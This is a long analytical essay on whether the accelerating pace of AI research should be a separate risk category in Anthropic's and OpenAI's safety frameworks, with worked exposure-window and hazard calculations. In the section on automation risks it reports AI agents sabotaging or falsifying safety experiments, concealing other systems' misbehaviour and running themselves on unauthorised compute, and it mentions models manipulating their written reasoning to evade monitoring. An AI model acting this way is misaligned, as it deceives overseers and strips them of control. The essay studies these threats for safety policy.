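Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which need not involve deaths. A defender can therefore make the bolder argument that a society suffers a catastrophe when it can no longer notice a change, decide how to respond and act in time.

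An institution's ability to respond to a problem depends on how quickly the problem develops. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can deal with a problem that takes five years to develop, but not with the same problem if it develops in one. The legislature has then lost a power it used to have, even though its members and procedures are the same. On this view, being too slow for the new pace is itself the loss, not the cause of a later one. A critic who holds everything fixed except speed therefore cannot hold this ability fixed.

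Losing a real part in decisions about its future could matter to a society even if no disaster follows. A rough comparison is an adult whom a court places under a guardian. The guardian may manage the person's money better and make his life more comfortable, but most people would agree that he has lost something important. Similarly, a society might come through a decade of very fast AI progress unharmed because AI systems happened to make good decisions, and its members might still regret having had no real part in making them.

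OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have begun to write in similar terms. Their essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for preserving "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". They value control for its own sake as well as for protection against accidents. But the limit they derive from this is on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and slow progress to the same level would breach it too. The essay therefore supports the value of control more than the idea that speed is what destroys it.

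Anthropic's threshold, with its concern about "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", is more closely connected to pace. When power shifts between countries over fifty years, governments have time to adjust their alliances and armed forces. Anthropic singles out rapid disruptions, which suggests that pace is part of what makes this outcome bad. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also counts capabilities as catastrophic if they would suffice either to disrupt key government institutions or to cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths.

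None of this shows that Anthropic regards acceleration as a catastrophe in itself, because its policy mostly treats speed as a cause of other threats. The wide definition allows acceleration to count as a catastrophe but doesn't require it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes it, because a legislature's failure to keep up does not itself cause deaths or measurable financial losses.

### Whether the wide definition admits too much

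A definition of catastrophic risk that could include rapid AI progress may also include almost any upheaval. The 2008 financial crisis destabilised global systems, and industrialisation and the internet did so more slowly. If a developer listed all such upheavals, its framework would cover social change in general and give little guidance on which models to hold back.

A defender of this view can narrow the definition by counting a disruption as catastrophic only if it defeats society's means of responding to it. In 2008, central banks cut interest rates and governments rescued banks within months. The response had serious faults, but the institutions behind it kept working. Industrialisation changed far more, but over generations, and states passed factory laws and built public schools along the way. Neither case would meet the narrower definition, but an acceleration that left governments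 permanently unable to catch up would.

The narrower definition would probably bring back persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework, because AI systems that could sway most voters would damage a society's ability to decide anything. A consistent defender of the definition may accept that. A bigger problem is that the thresholds in use do not test whether the definition is met. Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold pace measure AI progress, and neither company has shown that institutions able to cope at the ordinary rate would fail at those multiples.

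*Bare Minimum Mitigations* describes the lag of safety and governance behind AI capabilities as arguably a problem today. Few people would call the present a catastrophe, so anyone who argues that such a lag is catastrophic in itself has to identify the point at which it becomes so. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) of a closing window to establish safeguards before capabilities "outpace the institutions responsible for governing them", but he offers no test for telling when the window has closed.

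### Control that people cannot get back

A developer can end its own acceleration by stopping its training runs, which is the critic's best evidence that speed is not a lasting harm. But OpenAI's account of how people might lose control suggests a reason that stopping may not be enough.

OpenAI gave that account in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, which lists among the company's goals finding ways for people to stay part of the "self-improvement loop". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on the post, describes how people lose practical control over AI development when they cannot oversee research that they no longer understand. They may still hold the formal power to approve or reject the next model, but they would not know what they were approving.

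Speed makes lost understanding hard to recover because unreviewed work piles up. Suppose a laboratory's staff can properly review 100 experiments a week, and its AI systems begin to run 200. After a year the staff have 5,200 experiments left to review. Halting the systems would stop progress at once, but the staff would need another full year to catch up. The loss becomes permanent only if something prevents a halt that long, such as pressure from rivals that keep going, or if the systems resist correction.

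Many researchers hope that laboratories will use AI to help with the reviewing. Fortune (2026) reports that some people expect AI systems to find new ways to keep models aligned with human intentions, while many safety experts doubt that such progress would match the acceleration elsewhere. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. For example, OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because models now reason better without writing anything down and partly because they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He does not think the problem is insoluble.

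This is still a forecast. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale or pause. Between February and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also cited the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, though InfoCom notes that the company did not link it to self-improvement. The attack is evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but it is not much evidence about speed.

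OpenAI's September account also doesn't specify what kind of harm losing control of AI would be. In the passage Business Today quoted, AI could become "more dangerous, less aligned" after people had lost control, so the danger comes after the loss. Altman and Brockman's essay includes control itself among the things to protect. Only the second view makes irreversible loss of control a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

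Speed may not be the main cause of lost control, however. The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that handing AI development to AI means faster progress and "necessarily less and less human oversight". But the handover could reduce oversight at any pace. A laboratory that let AI do all of its research and never read the results would lose control even if the research went slowly.

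### Risks from automation and risks from speed

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* separates these two sources of danger more carefully than either company does. It came out of a two-day workshop where twenty people from universities, companies, civil society and government discussed how AI systems that do AI research might cause harm.

Risks from automation come from letting AI agents do the work, and they could arise even if AI progressed at its usual rate. Commercial pressure leads a company to delegate most of its research to agents, and people then see less of what happens inside it. Agents with aims of their own could plant dangerous knowledge in the training data of later models, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report the bad behaviour of other systems. They might also use computing power meant for experiments to run themselves without permission. A rogue employee could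 use the agents for similar purposes.

The speed of AI improvement creates two risks, adaptation lag and proliferation. Adaptation lag occurs when safety measures and governance fall behind what AI can do. Governments might miss a new threat because, when the paper appeared, the American and British institutes tested models only before outside release and could not track what companies used internally. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities. A thief who steals an ordinary model gets only what it can do at the time, but a stolen model that can improve itself could become much more dangerous months later.

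The workshop's thresholds keep the two apart as well. Agents automate most research when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The threshold for rapid improvement has four parts:

- AI agents can bring themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year.
- Those capabilities would suffice to disrupt key government institutions or to cause tens of millions of deaths.
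- The agents need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time.
- They need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

A laboratory could cross either threshold without the other. It might automate its research but run into obstacles and speed up very little. It might also speed up without an artificial researcher, if a model used a fixed method to write its own training material, learn from it and then write better material.

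This gives the defender a good argument for a separate entry. Suppose a developer solved every problem of automation, so that its agents were trustworthy and its staff understood everything the agents did. Governments, hospitals and software companies outside the laboratory would still have only months to prepare for abilities they had expected to face years later. Safeguards against sabotage would not give them more time. The example of the stolen model also strengthens the argument from unlisted harms, because tests on the day of the theft cannot show what the model will later be able to do.

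The paper gives less support to the claim that speed is itself a harm. It treats lag as dangerous because officials might miss emerging weapons or cyberattacks, and proliferation as dangerous because more people could cause extreme damage. Both lead to familiar kinds of harm. The paper also calls its accounts of rapid improvement speculative and allows that AI may never cross the threshold. It therefore supports a separate category for speed, but mostly as a separate cause of harm.

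### Why the cause of a doubling should matter

Anthropic's attribution clause counts a doubling only where automated research plausibly explains much of it. This creates a more pointed problem for anyone who thinks acceleration is bad in itself. If one developer doubled its pace by buying many more chips and another by handing its research to AI, and both released equally capable models on the same dates, governments would have exactly as long to prepare in each case. If lost time were the harm, the two cases would be equally bad, yet only the second meets Anthropic's condition. OpenAI similarly counts a fivefold pace only when a model causes the improvement.

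Proponents reply that automated research can speed itself up. A developer that doubles its research speed by spending more might go from twelve months per model generation to six, and it would stay at six until it spent more again. Suppose instead that the first generation takes twelve months and each new generation makes research one and a half times as fast. The next three generations would take 8 months, about 5 and about 3½. The first four would take about 29 months and the next four less than six. On this view, the process behind the doubling matters because it may keep shortening the time available.

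It is uncertain how long the acceleration would last. If each generation adds less speed than the one before, the intervals between generations may level off. OpenAI notes that computing power also limits its research and may become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

In his essay, Pachocki describes growth in computing power as the main driver of AI progress over many years, and new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. He calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". If he is right, a developer often couldn't tell how much of a doubling came from automated research and how much from the chips it ran on. For example, OpenAI's figures show that its researchers ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but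 the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

Anthropic requires only a plausible link to automation, so the clause may exclude few cases. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Almost any doubling at such a company would pass the test. The clause would mostly exclude sudden jumps at developers that use little AI in their own research.

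The reply explains why Anthropic should care about the cause, but only by treating the doubling as a warning that progress will get even faster. It gives no reason to ignore a fivefold or tenfold pace that came entirely from chips and would leave governments just as little time. Someone who believes that the loss of time is itself the harm should want Anthropic to add a threshold that applies whatever the cause. The present clause fits a narrower view, that acceleration becomes catastrophic when people can neither follow the research driving it nor expect it to level off.

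## The case for tracking speed even if it is only a risk factor

A developer can agree with the critics that speed is only a risk factor and still include it in its safety framework. A framework lists dangers, but it also sets out a procedure for handling them, and that procedure takes time. If fast progress leaves too little time to follow it, this weakens the precautions against every danger on the list.

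### Why the procedure needs time

Under their frameworks, developers test a model, find that it has crossed a capability threshold, build the safeguards that the threshold calls for, and then release the model. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) gives one reason to set thresholds in advance, which is that protection against weapons and advanced cyberattacks may take a long time to prepare. Developing safeguards in this order works only if a developer can finish the safeguards for one threshold before its models reach the next. Otherwise, how far the safeguards fall behind depends on how long they take to build and how much AI speeds up the building.

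Faster progress shortens the interval in biology, cybersecurity and every other category at once. Engineers call this kind of problem a common-cause failure, as when one flood disables all of a plant's backup generators. If the estimate for each danger were corrected separately, as critics of the speed category prefer, every team would have to make the same correction, and specialists who test models for biological skill are poorly placed to notice that the whole company has sped up.

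OpenAI's rules have already fallen behind its models once. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level in any category and expected to update its framework again before it had one. Astra then reached Critical in cybersecurity, apparently before the company had made that update. This delay in writing rules does not prove that any safeguard failed.

Outside review can fall behind in the same way. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. So when the review came out, Anthropic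 already had at least two newer models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and it was studying more recent data in parallel, so the lag did no known damage.

A critic can answer that faster progress does not make a framework fail if the developer follows it strictly, because the developer delays the release when safeguards take longer than expected. Faster progress would then only leave more models waiting for release. OpenAI also notes that it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so a rapid series of models below the next threshold may need little new safeguard work.

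This is a good answer for releases, but a model can do a great deal before then. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the problem in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). When AI does much of the coding and experiments, each new model arrives sooner, and there is less time to verify it before it helps to build the next one. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against biological misuse at the High level only before outside release. The company's later *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, also covers earlier stages, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring during internal use.

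A delay also puts a developer further behind when progress is fast. At double the usual pace, a developer that waits three months falls six months of ordinary progress behind a rival that does not wait. Faster progress therefore makes developers more tempted to shorten safety reviews, and it also makes those reviews harder to complete.

### A deadline at OpenAI and a rate at Anthropic

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement makes more sense as a deadline than as a description of danger, since it doesn't specify a harm. The company can use it to judge how far its investments in safety research, operations and security should have got before a model reaches Critical.

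However, OpenAI does little to enforce the deadline. The only safeguard it lists for the level is security controls that meet its High standard, which mainly protect a model against theft. It mentions the investments in research and operations in its description of the risk, but does not define how much progress is enough. OpenAI could therefore cross the level and meet the listed requirement by securing the model, with much of the safety research still to do.

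Anthropic's clearest statement of the middle view came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer. In a post of 5 November, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full, he wrote that the acceleration of AI progress matters for safety because "it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". He treats the models as the source of the risks and the pace of progress as what sets how fast those risks grow. "Determines" is a little strong, since the growth of risk also depends on the safeguards.

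McCandlish added that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories. This is a separate reason to include speed in a framework, since a developer that tracks speed has to measure it and say something about the result, while a test of a model's biological capabilities doesn't show how fast the next model will arrive.

This argument concerns the gap between the speed of AI progress and the speed of safety work, which neither company's threshold measures. As Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Pachocki's principle is that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. A laboratory that doubled the speed of both its progress and its safety work might satisfy that principle and still cross Anthropic's threshold, while one whose safety work stalled as progress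 continued at its ordinary pace would violate the principle without crossing either company's threshold.

### Blood pressure

Doctors routinely manage causes of harm that are not harms themselves. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but doctors still measure it at routine visits and treat it because it raises the chance of strokes, heart failure and kidney disease. It has its own guidelines and drugs, and doctors don't regard this as counting the strokes twice.

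Epidemiologists distinguish causal risk factors from markers. Changing a causal risk factor changes the chance of disease, while a marker only predicts it. Yellow stains on the fingers predict lung cancer because smokers have them, but removing the stains doesn't lower the risk. High blood pressure is a causal risk factor for stroke, since patients had fewer strokes in trials where doctors lowered it.

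It is less clear whether the speed of AI progress is a causal risk factor. Suppose a laboratory took twice as long to reach the same model. If its staff used the extra months to build and check safeguards, the risk would fall. If they did nothing with the time, the defences would be the same and the risk would hardly change. Speed is therefore a causal risk factor only where someone would use the extra time to reduce the risk.

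Whether speed causes risk or is only a sign of it affects what a developer should do after crossing a threshold. Anthropic counts a doubling in the pace of progress only where AI plausibly drives it, which treats the doubling partly as a sign of a process that may accelerate out of control. Such a sign is a good reason to test more often and more thoroughly, but slowing down makes sense only if speed is also a cause of the risk.

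The comparison between the pace of AI progress and high blood pressure fails because the evidence on AI is weaker. Doctors can compare large groups of patients with and without treatment, but AI has only one history and no control group. Doctors also know roughly how much a given fall in blood pressure reduces the risk of a stroke, and nobody has an equivalent figure for the pace of AI. Faster AI progress may also bring useful medicines sooner, whereas high blood pressure does the patient no good.

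### The rate at which a reactor's power rises

Nuclear engineering is a closer parallel because reactor operators limit a rate directly. Many research reactors shut down automatically if their power rises too fast, even when the power is far below its limit and a slower rise to the same level would be routine.

The limit exists because control takes time. When uranium atoms split, most of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going emerge at once, and fewer than one in a hundred emerge seconds later. Operators keep the reaction dependent on these late neutrons so that power changes slowly enough for the control rods to follow. If the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, power can multiply in a fraction of a second, before any operator can respond. A fast rise in power is dangerous because the controls can only work so fast, which is also why OpenAI fears a fast pace of AI research.

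A reactor also has a rated power that its designers have shown to be safe, and a slow increase in power stops at that level. AI development has no such level, so a laboratory could progress slowly and still build a model that nobody knows how to safeguard. A speed entry can therefore only supplement the capability thresholds.

AI progress is also harder to measure than a reactor's rate, which sensors show continuously. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and, according to Rodriguez, estimated that the company was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Reactor engineers can calculate a safe rate from known physics, but neither Anthropic's doubling nor OpenAI's fivefold pace is based on a calculation of how fast safeguards can respond. Shutting down a reactor also ends the danger from it, except for the heat left in the fuel, but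 when a laboratory stops, its rivals keep working.

Waiting periods between models would be the nearest equivalent to the automatic shutdown, but listing speed in a framework might lead only to extra testing.

### Three ways to write speed into a framework

Both companies have chosen a separate category. This makes someone responsible for tracking speed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives test results for every Tracked Category, and the company publishes findings for major releases. But a separate category invites people to demand that it have a harm of its own, and its safeguards apply mainly within that category. For example, a laboratory that crosses OpenAI's High level for self-improvement does not have to recheck its biological safeguards.

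Speed also fits poorly as a risk category because developers test one model at a time, while pace belongs to a company or an industry over many months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two Anthropic statements that illustrate this. In a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its speed threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it stated that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the direction of the research and the second is about a single model.

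A developer could instead write speed as a general trigger that tightens all the other entries. OpenAI's rule for models that undermine their safeguards already works this way, applying across all the Tracked Categories. Under a speed trigger, once progress passed a stated pace, the company would have to show for each High or Critical category that its safeguards would be ready in time for the next models. This avoids double counting, because deaths would still be counted under biology or cyber, but it would do nothing about dangers that have no entry yet.

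Anthropic's entry already works almost like a general trigger. At the speed threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case against catastrophic harm by users, thieves, its own staff and the AI systems themselves, which covers nearly every route to such harm in Anthropic's policy. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

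The pace chosen for such a trigger matters because a doubling of progress comes late. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers must already be working several times faster by then. In Anthropic's example, a year at double speed means an 81-fold effective scaleup. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the other 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, assumes for simplicity that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power then takes about 3² = 9 times the labour. Her range is roughly four to nine times, and she calls the later figures very uncertain.

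If she is even roughly right, a company's researchers would become several times faster before overall progress doubled, so a trigger based on their productivity would give more notice. OpenAI's High level, which refers to an engineering assistant for every researcher, is a trigger of this type. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, with lighter measures attached. However, the productivity data are weak. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, but METR drew that figure from informal polls and interviews.

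The remaining option is to set no speed threshold. A developer would instead test more often as progress sped up and act while its models were further below each danger level. A safety margin that gives six months' notice at the ordinary pace gives three at double the pace, so the developer would have to double the margin to keep the same notice. OpenAI has moved in this direction by adopting automated tests that suit more frequent releases, backed by periodic deeper studies. It also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

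This approach leaves the least room for argument over whether a line has been crossed, but it has practical limits. Quick automated tests may displace slow expert ones, and few capability scales are fine enough to show how far a model is from helping a novice make a weapon. Margins also cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

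The general trigger fits the middle view best, provided the framework keeps a short entry on who measures speed and how. The trigger would then set off the more frequent tests and wider margins.

### Whether developers would waive it

A trigger that is not tied to a specific harm may be easier to ignore. A manager who wants to release a model despite a finding of biological risk has to argue that the safeguards will prevent deaths, whereas one who wants to ignore a doubling in the pace of AI progress can usually say, truthfully, that nothing bad has happened.

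OpenAI's rules make this worry more concrete. The company may lower its safeguards in a category if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. One condition is that doing so must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which is easier to satisfy on paper for a category whose entry names no severe harm. Anthropic's threshold has a different weakness. Crossing it may oblige the company to do little, because its planned measures come largely from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

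But OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, even though those entries named harms. Anthropic's November filing also shows that a company can declare a speed threshold met based on a forecast, before any accident forces it to, although a company could also use a forecast to delay that declaration.

A general trigger partly solves the problem because it relies on the harms in the other entries. A manager who waived it would have to accept weaker evidence that the biological safeguards will be ready, so the argument would again be about deaths. A mild first consequence also helps, because a company has less reason to evade a rule that requires more testing than one that requires a halt.

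Outsiders could also judge whether the trigger has been reached. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had concluded that they had not. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help others go faster. Because publishing evidence about what drives an acceleration can add to it, the public may have to rely on an auditor's judgment.

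## Can the severity of faster progress be estimated?

A general speed trigger would compete with every other precaution for staff, money and computing power. To decide how much to give it, a developer needs to know roughly how bad faster progress would be. Risk analysts have a standard way to estimate the severity of an epidemic or a cyberattack, but critics of the speed category doubt that this method works for a rate of progress.

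### The usual method

Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a version for AI. An analyst estimates how likely a threat model is to come true and combines that probability with the deaths or financial losses it would cause.

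In an example with invented figures, twenty groups want to release a dangerous germ, and an AI model without safeguards gives each of them a 1-in-2,000 chance of succeeding in any month. The chance of an attack is then about 1 per cent a month. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, the model causes 100 expected deaths a month, which is the average over many repetitions of the same situation.

Any of those inputs could be badly wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise figures where there is little history to go on. In *Risk Tiers*, a report on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend stating a risk as an "X% chance of Y harm" where possible. They think cybersecurity suits this approach well, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing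 reporting systems will record many of them.

An analyst assessing a doubling in the pace of AI progress has no attacker whose chances they can estimate and no group of victims to count. The critic therefore argues that any death toll attributed to speed must come from biology, cybersecurity or loss of control.

### An exposure window in numbers

A developer can calculate how many deaths faster progress would add, even though the critic is right about where those deaths come from. The calculation uses the exposure window, the time between when a dangerous capability arrives and when safeguards against it are ready.

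Suppose the biological capability in the invented example is due in 24 months at the ordinary pace, and the safeguards need 18 months of work, starting now. Each month that the capability exists without safeguards carries a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. At the ordinary pace, the safeguards are ready six months early, so there is no period of exposure. If AI progress doubles in speed and safeguard work does not speed up, the capability arrives after 12 months and people are exposed for six months, which means about 600 expected deaths. At five times the ordinary pace, the capability arrives after 4.8 months and people are exposed for 13.2 months.

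| Pace of AI progress | Capability arrives | Window if safeguards take 18 months | Expected deaths | Window if safeguard work doubles in speed (9 months) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 24 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2x | 12 months | 6 months | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5x | 4.8 months | 13.2 months | 1,320 | 4.2 months | 420 |

The same results fit the form Caputo and colleagues recommend. If safeguard work continues at its ordinary speed, doubling the pace of AI progress gives about a 6 per cent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people before the safeguards are ready, and a fivefold pace gives about 12 per cent.

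In general, the window is 18 divided by the speed of safeguard work, minus 24 divided by the speed of AI progress, or zero if the result is negative. It is zero whenever safeguard work moves at least three quarters as fast as AI progress. Severity therefore can't be estimated from the acceleration factor alone, because the window also depends on the speed of safeguard work.

The expected deaths also don't rise in proportion to the speed. However fast AI progresses, people are exposed to this danger for at most the 18 months the safeguards take, so the expected deaths never exceed 1,800. Doubling the ordinary pace adds 600 deaths, while going from five times that pace to ten times adds only 240. A real acceleration would also bring forward other dangerous capabilities, each with its own period of exposure, so the total could keep rising.

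A developer that plans around its best guess of how long safeguards will take will tend to underestimate the harm from speed. If the safeguards are equally likely to take 6 months or 30, the average is still 18. But at the ordinary pace there is then an even chance of a six-month window, and expected deaths rise from zero to 300. At double the pace, they rise from 600 to 900.

All of these figures depend on the 1 per cent and the 10,000 deaths, which come from the biological entry. If an attack would kill 100 people instead, a doubling would cause six expected deaths, and a capability that harmed nobody would add none, however long its window lasted. The method also leaves out harms that nobody has listed, which are one of the main reasons given for a speed category.

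### Whether safeguards speed up too

The two halves of the table make opposite assumptions about safeguard work, and the evidence does not yet favour either. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether the acceleration resulting from AI taking over more of AI research would be good overall.

Automated researchers could work on safety as well as capabilities. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts when and how an attacker might strike. If such AI is easier to build than AI that helps people make weapons, faster research leaves defenders better prepared at any given level of danger. But safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If a system hides its misbehaviour, it can be difficult to tell whether a safety technique has worked, whereas a researcher can often see at once whether a model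 scores better on a coding test.

Many safeguards also depend on people outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues point out that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years, and that institutions may not move faster just because AI does. In the invented example, laboratory work might take six of the 18 months, and DNA suppliers and hospitals might need the other 12 to change their procedures. If AI made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the safeguards would still take 12.6 months. If AI progress were five times as fast, the window would be 7.8 months and the expected deaths about 780.

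Governments may respond to rapid progress by passing reforms sooner, as Chan and colleagues also say, or by rushing into broad rules that nobody can enforce. Many capabilities help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them, so the effect of faster progress depends partly on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers obtain the same model.

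### How faster progress could lower the risk

In the example so far, the safeguards are ready in time at the ordinary pace. Suppose instead that they take 30 months, which leaves a six-month window and 600 expected deaths even at that pace. If the capability and the safeguards both move twice as fast, the capability arrives after 12 months and the safeguards after 15. Faster progress then halves the expected deaths to 300, because people spend only three months in the dangerous period.

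The example works this way because the danger grows with every month of exposure. Philosophers call this a state risk. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since one is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he thinks the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of AI itself.

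In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turn the argument about state risk into an economic model. They assume that the yearly chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, depends on how advanced technology is. To get the total risk, they multiply the yearly chance at each level of technology by the years spent at that level, then add up the results.

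If three ten-year periods carry yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.1, 1 and 0.1 per cent, and the future after them is safe, the total chance of catastrophe is about 11 per cent. If technology moves twice as fast, each period lasts five years and the total falls to about 6 per cent. During the first ten years, however, the faster path carries a risk of about 5 per cent, against 1 per cent on the slower path, because the dangerous middle period begins sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise argue that an acceleration may look harmful to the people living through it and still make long-term survival more likely.

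Estimates of severity therefore depend heavily on the time horizon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a catastrophe ever happens. A developer's safety framework covers the next few models and much smaller disasters, so it could reasonably treat an acceleration as dangerous even if their conclusion is right.

Their result also holds only if the whole technology path speeds up evenly, including the parts that reduce danger. In their counterexample, the danger grows with the level of technology but falls as safety improves on a fixed timetable. If technology grows with the square root of time, for example, the chance of long-term survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, a catastrophe is certain. The left half of the table also keeps safety on a fixed timetable, with safeguards taking 18 months at every pace.

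Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a second reason to expect faster growth to help. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The yearly risk may rise and then fall, and faster growth brings the fall forward. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes this result as applying to an economy where humans are still in charge, and notes that a failure to coordinate could prevent it. Human control and coordination are both doubtful in the acceleration that OpenAI fears, which takes place among competing companies and could end in people losing control. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their conclusion may weaken or reverse if policy is far from the best available.

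They are less confident about step risk, which they call transition risk. In their model, if policy doesn't change, the total risk of developing a given range of technologies is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ − 1. The parameter ζ determines how the risk from each technology changes when developments come closer together. At ζ = 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, so speed makes no difference. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, while at ζ = 0.5 it cuts the risk by about 30 per cent. OpenAI's fear that new capabilities will arrive faster than its staff can check them amounts to a claim that ζ is above 1 for AI research. That may be true, but it needs evidence about how often rushed checks fail.

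In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth involves no trade-off between prosperity and survival. Growth can still be too fast, however, and a fivefold acceleration in a single field could well exceed the risk-minimising rate.

### One attempt to put numbers on AI

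In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies this reasoning to the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Operating a model carries a state risk each month, and building a stronger one carries a step risk that is the same at any speed. With no safety research, moving more slowly would therefore only add risk. Moving slowly helps when researchers use the time to produce knowledge that makes every later model safer.

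Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group estimates that the period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that strict safety rules would reduce the chance to about 40 per cent. Gan models those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce this reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove about 8 per cent of all later risk.

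The calculation uses cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Twelve months of safety research reduce that to 0.493, but waiting adds 0.018 because the first model already carries some danger. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 per cent chance. In this scenario, skipping the pause raises the chance of catastrophe by about 35 percentage points.

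That figure estimates the severity of faster progress, or at least of one way of going faster, but its accuracy depends on its inputs. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk stayed at 75 per cent, the same formula would give a risk of about 57 per cent after the pause. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76 per cent. Gan stresses that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms and describes the scenario as showing what the AI Futures Project's judgements imply.

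Timing also matters, because a pause with the lab's usual share of computing power on safety lowers the total risk only until about month 16. By then the existing model is dangerous to operate, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Gan assumes that the danger ends once the most capable system is complete, which makes a late pause look worse than it would if the danger continued.

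### The benefits of speed

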